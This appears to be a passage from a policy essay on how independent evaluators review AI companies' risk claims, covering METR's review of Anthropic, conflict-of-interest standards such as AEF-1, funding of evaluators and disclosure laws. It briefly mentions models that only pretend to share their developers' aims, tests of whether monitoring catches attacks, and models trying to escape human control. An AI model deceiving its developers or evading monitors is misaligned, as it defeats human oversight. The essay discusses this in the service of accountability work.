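The opposite accusation is that Anthropic presents the risk from AI that automates research as lower than its own evidence justifies. The direction of the alleged bias is clear, and critics had identified it before the August report appeared. METR (2026), in its original review of the February report, found the evidence too weak for the conclusion and criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The August report was therefore a fresh test of the accusation, though nobody had formally registered a prediction. Its public statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of progress was firmer than the private version.

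The stage of the work that each criticism concerns is also clear. The miscounted survey answer in February was an error in reading the results, and the August gap arose in the wording of the public version. Mowshowitz's complaint about conceded objections concerns the step from evidence to conclusion, and nobody has alleged that the company invented data.

This case also comes close to comparing how people with different incentives judge the same evidence. METR's staff, who don't gain from a model's release, saw the private report and preferred less reassuring wording, though they agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR's staff and Anthropic's share much of the same outlook, so someone with no stake in the company and no fear of catastrophe might disagree with both.

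Anthropic's openness with METR and its voluntary admissions of error are evidence against motivated reasoning, but they are stronger evidence against deliberate concealment, because people who don't notice their own bias have no reason to hide the documents that reveal it.

The charge of motivated reasoning would have looked much weaker if the private report had also said "not yet" without qualification, or if the company's known errors had overstated risk about as often as they understated it. Most understated it, but reviewers had mainly searched for errors of that kind.

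METR depends on Anthropic for access, which gives it a reason to be gentle, but it also has a reason to find problems, because a reviewer who never finds any may seem unnecessary. Mowshowitz has long feared an AI catastrophe. None of this matters much to the missing survey answer, because the completed questionnaire would show whether someone answered the question.

The charge passes most of the tests, but the evidence that the error was motivated rather than careless is modest. Suppose that a writer who wanted to stay below the threshold would choose the flat "not yet" 80 percent of the time, and that an honest writer in a hurry would choose it 50 percent of the time because it matched the company's best estimate. The wording would then raise the probability of a motive from 50 to about 62 percent. A second error with the same 80-to-50 ratio would raise it to about 72 percent, but only if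 the two errors had separate causes. It would add much less if the same hurried team wrote both passages.

### When the evidence is secret

METR could compare the two versions of the August report because it had seen both, which few others have. An outsider may reasonably object that these tests are of little use when companies keep the evidence private.

Some of these tests can be done without inside information. Anyone can ask an accuser which way the alleged bias pushed the work and at what stage, or check whether a report concedes a point and then ignores it. MCNAIR's critique of the biological and chemical risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 used only public evidence. It agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed Anthropic's higher threshold, but found that the decision rested too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts. However, outsiders couldn't have learned from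 the public report that Anthropic privately thought a doubling plausible.

For tests like that one, readers must again rely on testimony, this time from a reviewer with access. The ratio of 9 in the example assumes that the reviewer can see the important evidence and speak freely. Suppose instead that the company can veto the review and blocks half of the unfavourable ones. A favourable review that appears is still as strong evidence as before, because the company never blocks those. But a blocked review is a warning sign only to readers who know it was written. The threat of losing access can do more harm than the veto. If it makes a reviewer say "risk is low" 30 percent of the time when the risk is high, instead of 10 percent, the ratio falls from 9 to 3, and a favourable review should leave the reader 75 percent confident that the risk is low, instead of 90 percent.

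Readers can estimate such effects only if they know the terms of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had a veto over their October review and said their conclusions didn't change while the company read the draft. For the November assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The table doesn't let readers check the conclusion, but it shows which parts they have to take on METR's word.

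*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a more general remedy, a four-level ladder of disclosure for evidence that could help an attacker or a competitor. Its pilot check of ten AI alignment papers found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. One person coded all ten, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, so the result overstates the problem. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations seriously, so readers often learn where this research might be wrong from the people who did it, but seldom from anyone else.

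Secrecy shouldn't count as proof of motivated reasoning. A company might hide evidence because it is damning or because it would help a rival, and a critic who assumes the first should say what innocent secrecy would look like. But readers don't have to believe a company's claims when it withholds the evidence. Navaie argues that researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false, because a mistake could be irreversible. Readers can demand evidence from Anthropic, METR or a campaign group on the same grounds, without accusing anybody of bias. Someone who has seen only the public report can withhold belief that a model is safe without judging why the company believes it is.

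## Rules on independence and disclosure

Evaluators, companies and legislators have written rules on who may check a company's private evidence, who may pay for the check and what the published report must contain. Most of these rules are less than eighteen months old, and most apply only after someone has decided which danger to study.

### AEF-1 and METR's own test

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, is the nearest thing to a common standard for outside evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, and METR says its staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore wrote their own rules, which is common in young professions but gives outsiders a reason to read the standard closely.

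Under AEF-1, the company whose model is being evaluated may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy, and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist breaks these requirements into specific items, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. The standard also covers access and transparency.

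The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), would go further and rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the company or whose payment depends on what they find. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, be able to speak directly to the company's board, and keep their funding even if their report is unflattering. People with very different outlooks can agree on these rules, since the signatories include Daniel Kokotajlo, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI.

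The rules on control and payment mainly protect how results are interpreted and whether they are published. Access helps at an earlier stage, because evaluators who can use internal tools can build better tests and push a model harder. Only one condition affects which questions are studied. In it, the letter asks companies to embed several organisations with different viewpoints "across a range of priority risk areas", but doesn't say who sets the priorities.

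Besides a checklist, METR uses a thought experiment, the reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman used to criticize evaluators. Staff write down the full details of any conflict and how the person concerned contributed, then ask whether publishing it all would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment less. The answer depends partly on the person's role. A former OpenAI employee who drew the charts for a report on OpenAI might pass the test, while one who decided whether the risk was low might not.

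A test like this can catch conflicts that nobody thought to put on a list. But METR's own staff have to imagine the reasonable person, and people tend to trust their own colleagues. METR could reduce this problem by showing the written details to a few real outsiders. The test also covers only the staff on an assessment, not METR's donors or its need for future access.

Evaluators that follow AEF-1 can have very different finances. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to comply with AEF-1, 32 percent of Transluce's revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce may also accept payment from companies for evaluations, but it had not carried out any paid evaluations by November 2026. The policy is unusually informative,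 but it counts only donors who were employees when they gave, so the 32 percent would not include Anthropic shares donated by someone who had already left the company.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members in November, people involved in the project pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. On 3 December he published a second post, arguing that the standard is full of loopholes. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is roughly one page. About a third of AEF-1's 39 references are to the Forum's own members or authors, and Bak-Coleman found no discussion of the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

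Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented example. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that a harsh report would mean no further invitations. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says that no specific item on the checklist would catch any of this.

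The checklist item on employment is the easiest to criticise because it covers only concurrent employment at the company. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites Tom Cunningham, who moved from OpenAI to METR, and Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-authored a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

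Bak-Coleman's third case is the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment published in November. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate but didn't reveal the job talks. METR's wider policy made up for this failure, because METR disclosed the talks in the same document, along with the extra review it had arranged. A less scrupulous evaluator could have answered the checklist truthfully without disclosing the talks.

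A 48-month window like that of *PNAS* would reach back from December 2026 to December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. It would cover nearly all of the current AI boom, so many evaluators would have something to declare. That is acceptable for a disclosure rule, since a disclosure takes only a line of text, but a rule that barred all these people from evaluations would exclude much of the available expertise.

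A compromise used by cardiology societies might suit AI. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a guideline panel member who has a relevant tie discuss the recommendations it affects, but not vote on them. Similarly, an evaluator could let a former OpenAI employee help build tests for an OpenAI model but have others interpret the results.

The cardiologists also count ties to a company that makes a competing product. AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's shareholding but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor's control. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control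 over Goodfire. An investor's rivalry with OpenAI would also be a reason to suspect Goodfire of being too harsh, which isn't what most critics of evaluators fear.

AEF-1 covers shares held by a spouse or dependant, but not those held by a sister. It also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. That second gap would be hard to close, because an evaluator can't report holdings that its donors won't reveal, and pooled funds put another organisation between the donor and the evaluator. An evaluator could at least ask its largest donors about their stakes and publish which ones declined to answer.

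An evaluator's dependence on future access is even harder to address. Every evaluator that wants to work with a company again has this conflict, so disclosing it doesn't help readers distinguish between evaluators. A contract or law that guaranteed an evaluator access regardless of what its last report concluded would help more than disclosure.

The Forum can partly defend AEF-1 because it requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts in general, as well as those on the checklist. Under that general requirement, a conscientious brother in Bak-Coleman's story would have had to declare his sister. The Forum also calls these conditions a minimum and writes in its letter that "far more work will be necessary". But people who don't notice their own bias most need prompting, and checklist items on past jobs, job offers and relatives would add perhaps half a page.

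### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's mathematics test FrontierMath shows what disclosure rules can and can't prevent. Epoch AI released the test, a set of very hard original problems written by mathematicians, in November 2024, when the best models scored about 2 percent on it. The accompanying paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 percent, and Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper the same day.

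Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of OpenAI's role only then. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train models on them. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said that the contract had prevented the organisation from naming OpenAI until about the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

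Late disclosure mainly made the score harder to interpret. Readers in December needed to know that the company reporting the result had commissioned the test and seen the answers. Late disclosure also kept the mathematicians from deciding whether they wanted to work on a project for OpenAI.

Epoch AI responded by explaining who owned the problems and setting aside about 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It also ran its own tests, in which o3 scored about 10 percent when OpenAI released it to the public in April 2025. The difference from the result OpenAI announced in December doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was a different version, and the two tests used different sets of problems and probably different amounts of computing power. Epoch AI now names its corporate clients on its website.

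Withholding a set of solutions was the best part of the repair because it makes the score more trustworthy, whereas disclosure only gives readers a reason to doubt it. AEF-1's disclosure rule would have exposed the funding sooner, and the Forum's later demand for narrower confidentiality agreements would have addressed the cause of the delay. Neither would have changed OpenAI's decision to pay for a test of advanced mathematics, a skill that makes a model look impressive.

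### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, though that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

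Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes what the company looks for in evaluators. They need the expertise to see how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They should also be independent, meaning they hold no shares in Anthropic and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was already working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

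Six METR employees began working at Anthropic, with equipment and workspace from the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. The November assessment showed that both accounts are right, since METR freely published its verdict but not most of its best evidence.

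For that assessment, METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) pointed out that one passage Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity alone would not justify a redaction under the Forum's proposal.

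Putting a time limit on confidentiality might be the easiest improvement. Data on how fast Anthropic's research was moving in mid-2026 could be valuable to a rival now but nearly worthless by 2028. If Anthropic published it then, readers could check how well METR had judged it, and would know how far to trust METR's next report that relies on undisclosed data.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments, the programme that includes Goodfire. METR and Redwood Research had already made their shorter visit to test OpenAI's monitoring system. According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR employee had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring system in March. Such visits have a narrow purpose, but others can check their results more easily than a verdict on overall risk, because a monitoring system either catches a particular attack or misses it.

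Embedded evaluators can therefore examine how tests are designed and how results are interpreted, and can check the summary against the private evidence, but this doesn't guarantee reliable findings. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes that point, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Cotra, a METR employee, goes further in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), and worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make the kind of standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

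### Can METR check Anthropic?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, doesn't have enough staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It has also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. By that standard, Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

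The objection about authority is correct. A bank supervisor can use the law against a bank that refuses to cooperate, whereas METR can't delay a release, demand a document or fine anyone, and works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. The objection about staff also has some force, since the November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR can use money to hire more people, though not to gain legal powers, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

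The best answer to Gyges is that a reviewer can be useful without the power to give orders. METR, rather than a regulator, read the private version of Anthropic's August report and told the public that the company had been less sure than it sounded. Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, but because it announced the arrangement so publicly, it would have to explain why, and people would draw their own conclusions.

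METR also compares well with accountants in one respect. Accountants normally take money from the companies they audit, while Bot Mutiny reports that METR took none from Anthropic for the assessment. But accountants stay honest mostly because they can lose their licence, face lawsuits and must follow written standards, and METR has none of these safeguards. METR can expose a misleading statement by Anthropic if Anthropic lets it see the evidence, but it can't stop Anthropic doing something dangerous. Embedding is therefore no substitute for supervision by law, and the Forum's own letter says that it should add to other oversight instead of replacing it.

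Other critics of METR worry more about its beliefs than about its personal connections. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism. Conflict-of-interest rules handle this badly because they were designed for shares, jobs and relatives, not for a strong prior belief that AI is dangerous. Evaluators could state their estimate of the risk before they see the company's evidence, as forecasters did before the laboratory trial on biological weapons. Readers could then see how much the evidence changed that estimate. Hiring evaluators with different starting estimates would help more, but it would be difficult because few people who think the risk is negligible want to spend their careers measuring it.

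### Who should pay

The Forum wants evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess. On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced a deal with Accenture that fits this standard poorly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the evaluations. But Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has had a business group dedicated to Anthropic's products.

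When Anthropic announced that it was funding its own independent evaluator, it acknowledged part of the problem by saying that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It is paying now because no settled system exists.

Some people defend having the company pay its evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in larger and older industries. Apollo has a financial interest in this view because it sells evaluations, but unpaid work does limit the field to organisations that donors choose to fund. A billion dollars over five years, or $200 million a year, is far more than most evaluation nonprofits could raise.

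Banning payments that depend on the findings doesn't remove the financial pressure on evaluators to soften their reports. Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth $10 million a year, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it from 5 to 25 percent. The harsh report then reduces the evaluator's expected revenue for the following year by $2 million, even though the contract doesn't tie payment to the findings. That loss might matter less to a large firm with many clients than to a small one, but a large firm could also have other business with the same client to lose.

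Philanthropic funding replaces this link to the company with a link to the donor, who mostly has influence early, when choosing organisations and questions. An essay in Tech Policy Press also argues that philanthropic money is too unpredictable and scarce to support a large system of evaluations. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money.

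A pooled fund could reduce the $2 million penalty nearly to zero, provided that companies paid according to a fixed formula and had no say in who got the work. The proposed host, the Frontier Model Forum, is a weakness because it belongs to the companies. In its report on their practices, the Forum says that its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to supplement internal ones (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). A pool also wouldn't protect against a preference that all the companies share, such as for fewer tests. Outsiders would need to control the board.

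Governments are the only funders of evaluators that can also compel companies to cooperate. They already pay for some of this work, including METR's contract with the European AI Office. But officials' outlooks can also influence what they fund. An administration that calls AI risk a hoax could fund few tests for catastrophe, and another might drop tests for racial bias. Government funding therefore makes the choice of questions political, though voters can at least see who made it. A mixture of sources seems safest for now, because an evaluator with several kinds of funder can survive losing one.

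### What a report has to contain

Other rules apply to the document instead of the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the checklist that Reed and colleagues used to judge system cards. Staff of METR and SecureBio helped write it. Developers who follow it report what each test measured, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision. A developer who has to name in advance the score that would change its decision can't easily move the threshold after seeing the result. STREAM therefore covers earlier steps than most disclosure rules do, including the design of tests and the setting of the alarm threshold, but so far it applies only to chemical and biological dangers.

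Leon Staufer and three colleagues proposed a more general format, the audit card, in 2025. It has six headings: who the auditors were, what they covered, how they tested, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest or their access to the model. An audit card would help a reader notice if the claim "outside experts found no serious risk" rested on two days of testing the public version of a model.

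Navaie's ladder of disclosure, part of a code of epistemic norms published in July 2026, gives researchers options between publishing everything and asking for blind trust. METR's table of what it could and could not discuss is a practical example of this. The code has no enforcement mechanism, so for now it mostly gives reviewers a standard to cite.

All of these formats improve the reports that are published, but none would reveal that a report had been withheld. A company that commissioned four reviews and published only the most favorable could still complete a perfect audit card for it. Medical researchers addressed this problem by registering trials before starting them. AI evaluators could do the same by publishing a one-line entry for every review they agree to undertake, naming the company and the danger to be assessed. Companies might object that this would reveal unreleased models,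 but delaying each entry's publication by six months would address most of that objection.

### What the law requires

Voluntary rules bind only the companies that accept them. Several governments now require some publication, though few require an independent review.

| Law | Status | Publication and reporting | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; a report with each new model; serious incidents within 15 days | Not required, but developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
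| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Detailed report to regulators; a public summary where needed | Outside evaluation for companies that sign the code, with exceptions |

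The New York entry is based on *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audit as the first of its kind in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

Two provisions of California's law are directly relevant to what developers emphasize. One prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The other requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

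California's ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption is sensible, because without it companies would say as little as possible. But it means the law is aimed at lying and may well not cover a company that has sincerely convinced itself the risk is low. An independent audit is a better remedy for that kind of error, but California doesn't require one.

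The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. If the requirements are too strict, companies may find no one who qualifies and so be allowed to skip the evaluation. If they are too loose, companies could hire a consultant who is friendly to them.

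Laws also influence which questions companies and auditors ask. California defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A model that treats thousands of job applicants unfairly falls outside that definition. In Illinois, companies will still have chosen most of the questions if auditors end up checking them against the companies' own published frameworks.

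The European code comes closest to regulating that choice. Signatories must always assess four dangers, which are much the same as those in most companies' frameworks, and must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The company still decides which of the dangers it finds are serious enough to study further, but it must give regulators its reasons. None of the twelve frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' study committed a company to do that.
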